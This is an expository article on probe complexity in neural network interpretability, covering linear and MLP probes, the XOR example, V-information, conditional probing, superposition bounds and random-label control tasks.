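# Probe complexity as a measure of how recoverable a feature is from neural network activations

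## What a probe is, and why its success is ambiguous

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of a neural network's input from the numbers the network produces internally. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe predicts well on inputs outside its training data, those internal numbers carry information about the property. Researchers have used probes to look for grammar in language models, object classes in image classifiers and hidden backdoors in chat models. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky's *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) traces the idea to neuroscience, where classifiers predict what a person is looking at from recorded brain activity. Several groups applied the method to artificial networks around 2016.

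A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and the next layer does the same with the result. Researchers call the list that a layer outputs for a given input the activations, or the representation of the input at that layer. A feature is any property of the input that one might hope to read from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun, a sentence is in the past tense, or a photograph contains a lion. The network need not have been trained on labels for the feature. A language model trained only to predict text never receives part-of-speech labels, so if a probe can identify parts of speech from the model's activations, that seems to show something about what the training produced.

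Features can be graded by how complex a probe must be to predict them from a network's activations. The simpler the probe, the easier the feature is to recover. "Probe complexity" covers any measure of this kind. But a probe also learns, so with enough capacity it may compute the feature itself from information that the network merely passed along.

### One experiment, step by step

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran a typical experiment on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They probed for part of speech, with 45 possible tags for each English word.

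They froze the weights of the published ELMo and ran it on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that linguists have annotated for grammar. For every word, they collected the first layer's activations, which are a list of numbers, and paired them with the correct tag. They then trained a probe on the pairs from 39,832 sentences to predict each word's tag from its activations. On sentences outside that training set, a linear probe, the simplest kind, named the right tag 97.2% of the time.

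Freezing the network matters because training the probe would otherwise change the network to suit the probe, and the score would then apply to a different network. Freezing also saves computation, because activations can be saved once and reused throughout training. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, could run about 100 images a second through their image classifier, but could read saved activations from disk at 6,000 images a second.

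Testing a probe on held-out data guards against memorisation of the training examples, though a careless split can still leak the answer. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb. They let no target verb form appear in both the training and the test sentences, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising that "walked" is past tense.

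Even a clean score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as on the network and its training data, so it never measures the network alone.

### Kinds of probe, and what capacity means

Write h for the activations of one word or image. A linear probe computes

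softmax(Ah + c)

where the matrix A has one row of weights per label and c holds one constant per label. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no feature a single weighted sum with a threshold will do, and the probe amounts to a flat boundary that cuts the space of activations in two.

Other features belong to pairs of words. In "red car", the word "red" depends grammatically on "car", and a probe for such links has to pick the right partner for each word out of the whole sentence. Hewitt and Liang used a bilinear probe, which scores word j as a partner for word i by

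hⱼᵀAhᵢ + c

and then applies the softmax across the sentence. An MLP probe (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the constants, it computes

softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

and with two, softmax(W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁h))). Here g is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without g the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix and the probe would be linear again. With it, and with enough hidden units, an MLP can approximate almost any function.

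Capacity is the richness of the set of functions a probe can learn, and researchers can adjust it in several ways. They can change the probe's depth, which is the number of hidden layers, or its width, which is the number of units in each layer. Hewitt and Liang reduced the width from 1,000 units to as few as 2. Researchers can lower the rank of a linear probe by writing A as a product of two thin matrices, so that its output depends on the activations only through a few weighted sums. They can also penalize large weights, which rules out functions that need them, or use fewer training examples. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400, reasoning that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than an arbitrary list. These adjustments can't be compared on a single scale. For example, it isn't obvious whether a narrow probe with two hidden layers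 has more capacity than a wide probe with one.

### Two bits

The smallest example of the problem has two activations, a and b, each 0 or 1. The feature is their exclusive or (a XOR b), which is 1 when they differ.

| a | b | ab | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four inputs are plotted as the corners of a square, the 1s sit at the ends of one diagonal and the 0s at the ends of the other, and no straight line separates them. Suppose a linear probe ua + vb + c were positive exactly when the feature is 1. The two corners where the bits differ would require u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, which add up to u + v + 2c > 0. The two corners where the bits match would require c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, which add up to u + v + 2c ≤ 0 and contradict the first result. Of the sixteen yes-or-no functions of two bits, only XOR and its opposite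 cannot be separated by a line. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, says this fact helped cause a slump in neural network research that began around 1969.

A line can still classify three of the four corners correctly, but standard training does not find such a line. When the four cases are equally common, the usual loss function is lowest with both weights at zero, so the probe outputs one half for every input. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested this by hiding two random bits in lists of 64 numbers and training probes to predict whether the bits were equal. A linear probe scored 0.501, which is about chance. A quadratic probe, which can also weight the products of pairs of activations, scored 1.000. It had 2,145 coefficients, compared with 65 for the linear probe.

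Now add the product ab to the activations as a third number. The feature becomes linear, because

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

as the table confirms row by row. The fourth corner has moved up out of the square, and a flat plane can pass between the 1s and the 0s. A linear probe on (a, b, ab) needs only the weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of one half.

An MLP probe can compute the product itself from the original (a, b). Two hidden units, g(a + b) and g(a + b − 1), are enough. On these four inputs, the first unit equals a + b, and the second equals ab because it is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The first unit minus twice the second equals a XOR b.

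Both probes score 100%, but the linear probe reads a coordinate that was already in the activations, while the MLP computes the coordinate itself. A bilinear probe, though linear in each word's activations separately, can also compute it if a is in one word's activations and b is in the other's, because it multiplies the two.

The size of the weights a probe needs can also affect which feature it learns. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy network whose neurons let a linear probe read both a plain input and the XOR of two inputs. Reading the XOR requires weights of up to 40/3, compared with a maximum of 4 for the plain input, and its weights taken together are about 2.4 times as large. A probe penalised for large weights will therefore tend to learn the plain input when the training data don't distinguish between the two.

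### Recovered or learned

A high score can mean either that the network computed the feature and the probe recovered it, or that the network only kept the information needed to compute the feature and the probe learned to compute it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a property that is encoded in a representation from one that is merely computable from it.

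Real results seldom show which reading is right. On the task of finding grammatical partners, Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe scored 89.0%, an MLP with one hidden layer 92.3% and an MLP with two 93.9%. The extra five points might be syntax that ELMo stores in nonlinear form. They might equally be syntax that the larger probe worked out from ELMo's word vectors. (Hewitt and Liang's own remedy was to compare each score with the same probe's score on random labels, a difference they call selectivity.)

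The design of an experiment sometimes shows whether the model or the probe computed a feature. Subject–verb agreement is a form of XOR, since "the keys are" is correct because the two words match in number, not because they are plural. Lee and Kondor took subjects and verbs from text that they had run through Pythia, a family of small open language models, and trained probes to decide whether a given subject and verb agreed. A linear combination of simple word-level scores reached an AUROC between 0.733 and 0.755, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that could multiply scores together reached 0.901 to 0.955. Each subject and verb came from different sentences, so Pythia had never processed the two words together and cannot have compared them. The probe made the comparison, using the number of each word, which it got from Pythia.

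*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) tested probes on networks that model atoms. It subtracted from their activations everything that a linear formula could predict from chemical composition, then probed what was left for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe had an R² (the share of variation it explained) of about −0.003, while gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, reached between 0.68 and 0.95. The trees could recover the mass because the subtraction had left nonlinear traces of composition behind. The paper treats the trees' scores as inflated and recommends linear probes. That seems right if the question is what remains linearly readable, but the trees' scores correctly showed that the subtraction had not removed all the information about composition.

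A powerful enough decoder could name the objects in view from signals in the eye, but nobody would conclude that the retina recognises objects. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call this extreme case "decoding from the retina". Hewitt and Liang make the same point about neural networks. If the activations keep all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough examples.

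### Present, accessible, used

Much of the confusion comes from conflating three claims about a feature. A feature is *present* if the activations determine it. It is *accessible* if a limited decoder can recover it from them. It is *used* if the network's later computation depends on it.

XOR is present in (a, b), since the two bits determine the answer, but a linear probe cannot access it. Adding ab makes it linearly accessible. Accessibility always depends on the kind of decoder, and a later measure called V-information includes the decoder in its definition. Accessibility to a probe also doesn't establish whether the network uses the feature. If the network's output depends on a alone, a linear probe on (a, b, ab) will still read XOR perfectly, although the network never uses it. If the next layer instead contains the two hidden units described above and passes the result to the output,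 the network uses XOR even though a linear probe on (a, b) cannot recover it.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at telling black pieces from white, with 62% to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when classifying each piece as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move. A piece's colour is the XOR of its ownership and whose turn it is. The first result could have been mistaken for evidence that the network did not track the board at all.

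A probe's score, high or low, does not show whether a network uses the information being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at the objects' positions for ones from another image flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but the same swap no longer affected the answer. To test whether a network uses the information, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing it and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

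### Why linear, and why not

Alain and Bengio's case for linear probes rests on the difference between how much information a layer holds and how easily that information can be used. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so no layer can hold more information about the correct label than its predecessor. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 possible labels, a linear probe's error rate fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last layer they probed, because later layers had made the information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion. The image file's raw code holds more information than the photograph, but a person could only recognise the lion in time to run by looking at the photograph. A network's final step is itself a linear classifier, so a linear probe measures how close each layer's activations are to a form which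 that step can use. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, which means that it can't get stuck in a false minimum and the result doesn't depend on luck. MLP probes lack that guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use them.

The early argument for MLP probes was that networks need not store useful properties linearly. Conneau and colleagues used 100,000 training sentences for each of their ten tasks so that they could train large nonlinear probes in case the properties were "non-linearly encoded". Ivanova and colleagues add that most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear, so a linear probe can understate how much information the next layer can extract. Larger probes can also miss information. One encoder that Conneau and colleagues tested had learned to compress a sentence into a single vector from which a decoder could reconstruct it, which requires information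 about the sentence's words. Yet an MLP probe trained to identify which of 1,000 words the sentence contained was right only 17.5% of the time. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vector may encode the words in a form too complex for their probe to extract.

Researchers still disagree about how expressive a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes one camp that wants the smallest probe, so that success can be credited to the representation, and another that wants the most expressive probe, so as not to underestimate the information in the representation. Its experiments start with a linear decoder and add progressively wider MLPs to it, measuring how much more each one recovers.

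## What theory says a limited decoder can recover

Information theory gives exact meanings to two of the three claims about a feature: that it is present in the activations, and that some decoder can access it. Claude Shannon's theory of 1948 deals with presence. Shannon measured uncertainty about a quantity Y by its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y and the unit is the bit. A yes-or-no feature that comes out yes half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. Seeing the activations h leaves a remaining uncertainty H(Y | h), and the reduction is the mutual information:

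I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

Nothing in this definition limits the effort of getting from h to Y.

### Why an unlimited probe never prefers a later layer

Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality, which states that computation cannot add to it. If a network computes h from an input x and nothing else, then

I(h; Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

Suppose a probe had unlimited size and training data. Given the raw input x, it could repeat the network's calculations to get h, then apply the best rule for predicting Y from h. It would therefore do at least as well on the raw input as on any layer, and at least as well on an early layer as on a later one.

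Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing is nevertheless best understood as estimating mutual information. A probe q assigns a probability to each label, and its average loss in bits is

loss(q) = H(Y | h) + D(q)

where D(q) measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. D(q) is zero for a perfect probe and positive for any other, so H(Y) minus the loss never exceeds the mutual information. Every probe gives an underestimate, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest one. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advised researchers to use the best-performing probe they could train, however complex. In terms of mutual information, they argued, there is "no difference" between recovering a feature and learning it.

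The same argument undermines the question of what a layer encodes. Suppose a network never gives two different sentences the same activations. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from its activations, so the inequality would hold in both directions, and the activations would contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on the assumption that its activations are always unique. A perfect probe on BERT would therefore measure a property of English, namely how far its sentences determine their own grammar.

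Uniqueness was a plausible assumption in 2020, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved it for decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most current chatbots, though not BERT's type. If the weights start random and training takes a finite number of steps, then with probability one no two prompts produce the same activations at their last token (a word or piece of a word). The proof assumes smooth activation functions, and coarse rounding could still make two prompts' activations match. Nikolaou and colleagues found no matches in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the activations there.

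The theorem holds even before training. If a text determines a feature, the activations of almost any such network contain that feature in Shannon's sense, so its presence is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements showed that real probes fall well short of perfect ones. They probed BERT for part of speech in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and fastText's vectors left 0.39. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText 0.23, and BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Perfect probes would have done at least as well with BERT in every language, because BERT's activations determine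 the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The real probes therefore missed some of the information in BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but did not attempt one.

### V-information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of the information that an observer with limited computation can use. They explained the need for it with an encrypted message. Anyone who intercepts a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, holds all the information in the original, because with unlimited computation they could decrypt it. The encrypted text therefore has the same mutual information with the message's topic as the plain text does. But without the key, a reader with realistic computing power learns almost nothing about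 the topic.

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with one who must pick a prediction rule from a stated family V, such as all linear probes or all MLP probes of a certain size. Each rule f takes the activations and returns a probability for every value of Y. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the family allows:

H_V(Y | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[h](Y)]

Here E is the average over inputs, and "inf" is the value the loss can approach, even if no single rule reaches it. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who sees no activations and must give the same probabilities every time. The V-information is the difference:

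I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

The family V has to include rules that ignore the activations, such as a linear probe with all its weights set to zero. This guarantees that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information. If V is a suitable family of linear regressions, V-information equals the variance that the regression explains, up to a constant factor, so R² is a rescaled form of V-information.

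Take the two random bits a and b again, with a XOR b as the feature Y and linear probes as the family. The bits differ half the time, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. A linear probe gives each case a score s = ua + vb + c and turns it into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the bits differ. The two cases where the bits match have scores c and u + v + c. The two where they differ have scores u + c and v + c. Both pairs have the same sum, whatever the weights. Call it 2t. Because the loss is a convex function of the score, the probe does best when both scores in a pair equal t, and its average loss is then

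½ log₂(1 + eᵗ) + ½ log₂(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This is never less than 1, and it equals 1 only when t is zero. The best linear probe therefore outputs one half for every input, and

I_V((a, b) → Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

Now add the product ab as a third coordinate. The score s = w(a + b − 2ab − ½) is w/2 when the bits differ and −w/2 when they match, so the loss is log₂(1 + e^(−w/2)) in all four cases. It is 0.68 bits for w = 1 and 0.01 bits for w = 10, and it approaches zero as w grows. So

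I_V((a, b, ab) → Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after. The V-information for MLP probes with two hidden units is also 1 bit in both cases, since these probes can compute the product themselves.

Multiplying a by b creates V-information for the linear family, although the data-processing inequality rules out any such gain in mutual information. The argument for the inequality fails here because it relies on a probe that can repeat the network's calculations, and a linear probe on (a, b) can't multiply the bits. Decryption creates V-information for the same reason, as did the later layers of the image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed.

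V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure in high-dimensional data such as activations. Xu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error of estimating V-information from N examples. For typical families the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times the data halves it. The bound is looser for richer families, which is a practical drawback of large probes even for researchers who accept the case for using them.

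Pimentel and Cotterell's *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the observer by restricting the data it can learn from, rather than the family of rules it can use. The resulting measure also violates the data-processing inequality, so computation can make a feature easier to extract. V-information is computed from the best rule in the family, regardless of how many examples a probe would need to find it. Codelength, another measure of effort, accounts for the number of examples.

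### Subtracting what the input already provides

A layer can have high V-information about a feature that was already accessible in the network's input. For example, most English words have one usual part of speech, so a linear probe can often read a word's part of speech from the word vectors that enter the network. Researchers commonly correct for this by probing those vectors as a baseline and subtracting that score from the layer's.

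*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) identifies a flaw in that correction. A layer might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Few words are ambiguous, so the layer would score below the baseline, and the subtraction would give a negative result even though the layer contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

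Their remedy is to give the baseline B to both probes. One probe receives B together with the activations h, the other receives B with zeros in place of h, and the difference in their scores estimates

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

The two-bit example shows how much subtraction and conditional probing can differ. Suppose the baseline is (a, b) and a layer outputs only the product ab. When ab is 1 the bits match, and when it is 0 they differ two times out of three, so a linear probe on ab alone gains 0.31 bits about a XOR b. A linear probe on the baseline gains nothing, so subtraction gives the layer a score of 0.31 bits. With conditional probing the score is the full bit, because a linear probe that receives a, b and ab together can compute a XOR b perfectly.

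Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo's two upper layers, with linear probes and with the input word vectors as the baseline. The results are in bits of V-information:

| Feature | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
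| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With subtraction, part-of-speech information appeared to fall by a fifth between the layers. Conditional probing halved that drop; the other half arose because the second layer retained less of the information already in the input vectors. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT with twelve layers, subtraction also suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the upper layers. Conditional probing showed that the part derived from context persisted into much deeper layers. It did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment, which suggests that the correction matters most when the input alone nearly determines the feature.

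### Many features in one layer

V-information deals with one feature at a time, but a network has to store many features in the same activations. A layer with d activations can have at most d directions at right angles to one another. Many researchers think language models store far more than d features by using overlapping directions, which they call superposition.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two ideas that researchers had often treated as equivalent. Linear representation concerns how the network writes features. It means that the activations are a sum

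h = z₁r₁ + z₂r₂ + … + zₘrₘ

in which zᵢ is the value of feature i for the current input and rᵢ is a fixed list of d numbers, the feature's representation vector. Linear accessibility concerns reading. It means that each feature has a probe vector pᵢ, a list of d weights, whose weighted sum of the activations comes within a tolerance ε of the feature's value:

|⟨pᵢ, h⟩ − zᵢ| < ε

The angle brackets stand for that weighted sum. Putting the expression for h into it gives

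⟨pᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ⟨pᵢ, rᵢ⟩ + Σ zⱼ⟨pᵢ, rⱼ⟩, summed over all j other than i

If ⟨pᵢ, rᵢ⟩ is 1, the first term is the value the probe should output. The sum that follows is interference from every other active feature j, which shifts the reading of feature i by an amount that depends on ⟨pᵢ, rⱼ⟩.

Representation vectors can overlap without causing interference. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a network adds (1, 0) to its activations for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". These vectors are not at right angles, but the probe vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" read both features exactly, because each is at right angles to the other feature's representation vector. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction that represents it. Garg and colleagues constructed codes in which these two directions are almost at right angles for every feature. When features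 outnumber dimensions, though, no choice of probe vectors removes all the interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features f₁ and f₂ in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability q and otherwise 0, and the network stores only h = f₁ − f₂. One decoder outputs g(h) for f₁ and g(−h) for f₂, where g again replaces negative numbers with zero. It is wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel and it outputs zero for both. This happens with probability q², so the decoder improves as the features become rarer, and its R² is 0.99 at q = 0.01. The best linear regression has an R² of one half for every q, because h depends equally strongly on both features.

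Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) use this difference to define two forms of superposition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A feature is in linear superposition if some linear decoder recovers it to a chosen R², and in non-linear superposition if only non-linear decoders do. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

The limit of one half applies to a linear probe that outputs the feature's value. A linear probe with a threshold can instead classify the feature as active whenever h exceeds ½. It is then wrong only when both features are active, as is the decoder that uses g. Whether a feature counts as linearly accessible can therefore depend on whether the researcher has the probe predict a number or a class.

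### How many dimensions a linear decoder needs

Suppose a layer stores m features, at most k of which are active on any input. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions d the layer needs for a decoder to recover every feature on every input.

Results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, show that when k of m features are active, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a suitable nonlinear decoder to recover them. Of all the sets of feature values that could have produced the activations, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This method uses the fact that few features are active, which a fixed weighted sum cannot do.

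Garg and colleagues proved that about k² log m dimensions suffice for linear decoders, and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The k² factor comes from the way interference adds up. If each feature is assigned a random vector with entries ±1/√d, which also serves as its probe, then in the worst case all k active features push a reading in the same direction. Each must therefore contribute less than ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Random vectors satisfy that condition for every pair of features once d reaches about (k/ε)² log m.

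A cleverer choice of vectors can't improve much on this. If d is too small, a theorem by Noga Alon implies that any large enough group of features contains a pair in which one disturbs the reading of the other by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then shows that there are enough of these pairs for 2k different features to disturb the same probe by that much. At least k of them shift its reading in the same direction. An input that activates exactly those k features moves the reading by more than ε, so the probe fails.

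The gap widens quickly as more features become active at once. For a layer that stores a billion features, the formulas give these increases when k rises tenfold, from 10 to 100:

| Decoder | Formula for d | Increase in d |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear (sufficient) | k log(m/k) | about 9 times |
| Linear (necessary) | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | about 44 times |
| Linear (sufficient) | k² log m | 100 times |

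These formulas omit constant factors, so they describe how the required width grows, not the width that a particular network needs. With k fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for both kinds of decoder. Linear decoding needs a large number of dimensions only when many features are active together.

Many probes add a constant, or bias, to the weighted sum and pass the result through an activation function such as g, but this hardly helps. Garg and colleagues proved the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, where a probe only has to give every input with the feature a score above some threshold and every other input a score at or below it. A bias only moves the threshold, and an activation function that rises with its input keeps the scores in the same order. So if a probe with both additions can separate the "on" inputs from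 the "off" ones, the plain weighted sum can too, with a different threshold.

That argument doesn't apply to MLP probes, whose hidden units combine several weighted sums. Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders as an open problem, so we don't know how far a typical MLP probe closes the gap between linear decoding and compressed sensing.

### Worst cases and typical inputs

The k² requirement comes from demanding success on every combination of k features, including ones that never occur in real text. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixes one set of active features, draws all the feature directions at random, and requires only that a linear decoder read every feature correctly with high probability. The disturbances then vary in sign and largely cancel, so their sum grows like √k instead of k. About k log m dimensions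 suffice, which is close to the figure for nonlinear decoding.

Both proofs give explicit constants, so they can be roughly compared. The figures here assume a billion on-or-off features, a tolerance of one half, no noise and a 1% chance that the random directions fail. To handle every combination, Garg and colleagues' construction calls for about 37,000 dimensions with 10 active features and 3.7 million with 100. To handle one given combination, Vompa's formula calls for about 2,100 dimensions with 10 active features and 21,000 with 100. Smaller widths might also work, since the proofs show only that these are sufficient.

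Vompa's result is consistent with the lower bound because it allows the decoder to fail on some combinations. It also assumes that the feature directions are random and independent, which may not be true in trained networks. Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

Training can fit the directions to the data. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and rebuild lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When compression was heavy or training penalised large weights, the networks gave similar directions to words that tend to appear together. The interference was then useful, because the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". A linear decoder can work well with few dimensions in such a code, because the features seldom vary independently. But a linear probe for "Christmas" will also respond partly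 to "December", so it may do well on ordinary text and badly on an unusual combination such as Vompa's example of Christmas in July.

We have only indirect evidence on whether trained networks hold much that linear decoders miss. Vompa tested sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features with few active at once. A standard sparse autoencoder estimates the features in a single step, using weighted sums and a cutoff. Vompa compared it with two versions that refine their estimates over many steps. On CLIP, an image network, both versions raised the share of variance explained from 0.70 to 0.76. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the share was 0.999 for all three methods. When Vompa replaced Qwen's real activations with the reconstructions, one multi-step version damaged the model's predictions less than half as much as the standard method did, while the other, with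 its longest refinement, damaged them more than the standard method. The gains on CLIP fit the idea that some features lie beyond single-step decoding, but the Qwen results are too mixed to support a general claim.

### Choosing the decoder family

All these results take the decoder family V as given. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the reasons for choosing V must come from outside the theory. They treat V as a hypothesis about how the network stores a feature, so high V-information for linear probes supports the hypothesis that the network stores the feature linearly.

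Ivanova and colleagues base the choice of probe on the purpose of the experiment. A researcher who only wants to know whether a feature is predictable, for example to diagnose a disorder from brain scans, has no reason to limit the probe. A researcher studying how a network organises its features learns most when a very simple probe succeeds, because a simple relationship is surprising in a highly nonlinear network. Testing whether later layers could use the feature requires a probe that resembles those layers.

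Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, turned that last idea into the rule that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activations. For the final layer of most networks, this means a linear probe with a softmax, as Alain and Bengio recommended. For the middle of a transformer, Pimentel and colleagues chose the attention head, the component that combines information from different words. A head computes a score for each pair of words i and j, (Krᵢ)ᵀ(Qrⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are their activations and K and Q are matrices of weights. The probe had the same form but learned its own K and Q to predict the grammatical tree of a sentence.

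They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's best layer, 27.7 from ALBERT's and 25.5 from RoBERTa's. Earlier syntax probes had in effect required K and Q to be equal. That restriction lowered the best English result to 23 bits, so a seemingly small change to the family missed at least 5 bits that an attention head could have extracted.

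Matching a probe to the component that reads a feature requires knowing which component that is and how it reads the feature. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), which tries to predict errors that language models make when they combine concepts, assumes that a model decodes its own features by an imperfect linear method. If the model decodes them nonlinearly, a different measure of interference determines which features it can recover. Even when the probe matches the component, the component may extract less than it could. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced their trained probe with BERT's own attention heads, no head produced scores that closely resembled a grammatical tree. Several heads may each compute part of the tree, or BERT may make little use of the trees that its heads could recover.

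## Controls with random labels

Choosing a family of probes limits what they can compute, but each probe still learns from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring that learning by training the same kind of probe again on the same activations, with random labels in place of the real ones. No network could have learned the random labels in advance, so the probe has to learn them itself.

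### How a control task works

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one of the 45 tags to each distinct word in the corpus. If "the" got the tag for plural nouns, every "the" in the training and held-out sentences would carry that tag. They drew each tag about as often as it occurs in real text, so the random labels had a similar mix of tags to the real ones.

Because the labels are random, neither a word's grammar nor its neighbours helps to predict them. But each word always has the same label, so a probe can still memorise the labels. It has to identify the word from its activations and output the label that the word had in training. The highest possible score is the share of held-out words that also occur in the training sentences, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

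The task of finding each word's grammatical partner needs a different design, because the answer is a position in the sentence and sentences vary in length. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word.

They called these tasks control tasks, and defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

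These are their results on ELMo's first layer, with no limits on the probes beyond a default width of 1,000:

| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Grammatical partner | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
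| Grammatical partner | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Grammatical partner | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The MLP with one hidden layer beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, since a probe that can memorise 93% of arbitrary tags could also have memorised the usual tag of most words. The linear probe has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

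Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives the example of a language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network that does not distinguish R from S. If the activations identify each word, a probe can memorise which words are R and which are S. It will then score well, and a researcher may credit the network with a distinction that the probe learned from its training labels.

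When predicting grammatical partners, the MLP with one hidden layer did better on the random rules than on real grammar. The paper's text gives the bilinear probe's selectivity as 16.7, but its table lists that figure for a probe trained with dropout. Selectivity on this task is not comparable with selectivity on part-of-speech tagging, because a probe has to memorise one of 45 tags per word for the tagging control and only one of three rules per word here.

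### Which limits on capacity raise selectivity

Researchers usually limit a probe's capacity to stop it from doing much better on its training data than on new data. A probe can meet that goal and still memorise words, because the same words appear in the new data. Hewitt and Liang therefore tested which limits lower the score on random labels without lowering the score on the real ones.

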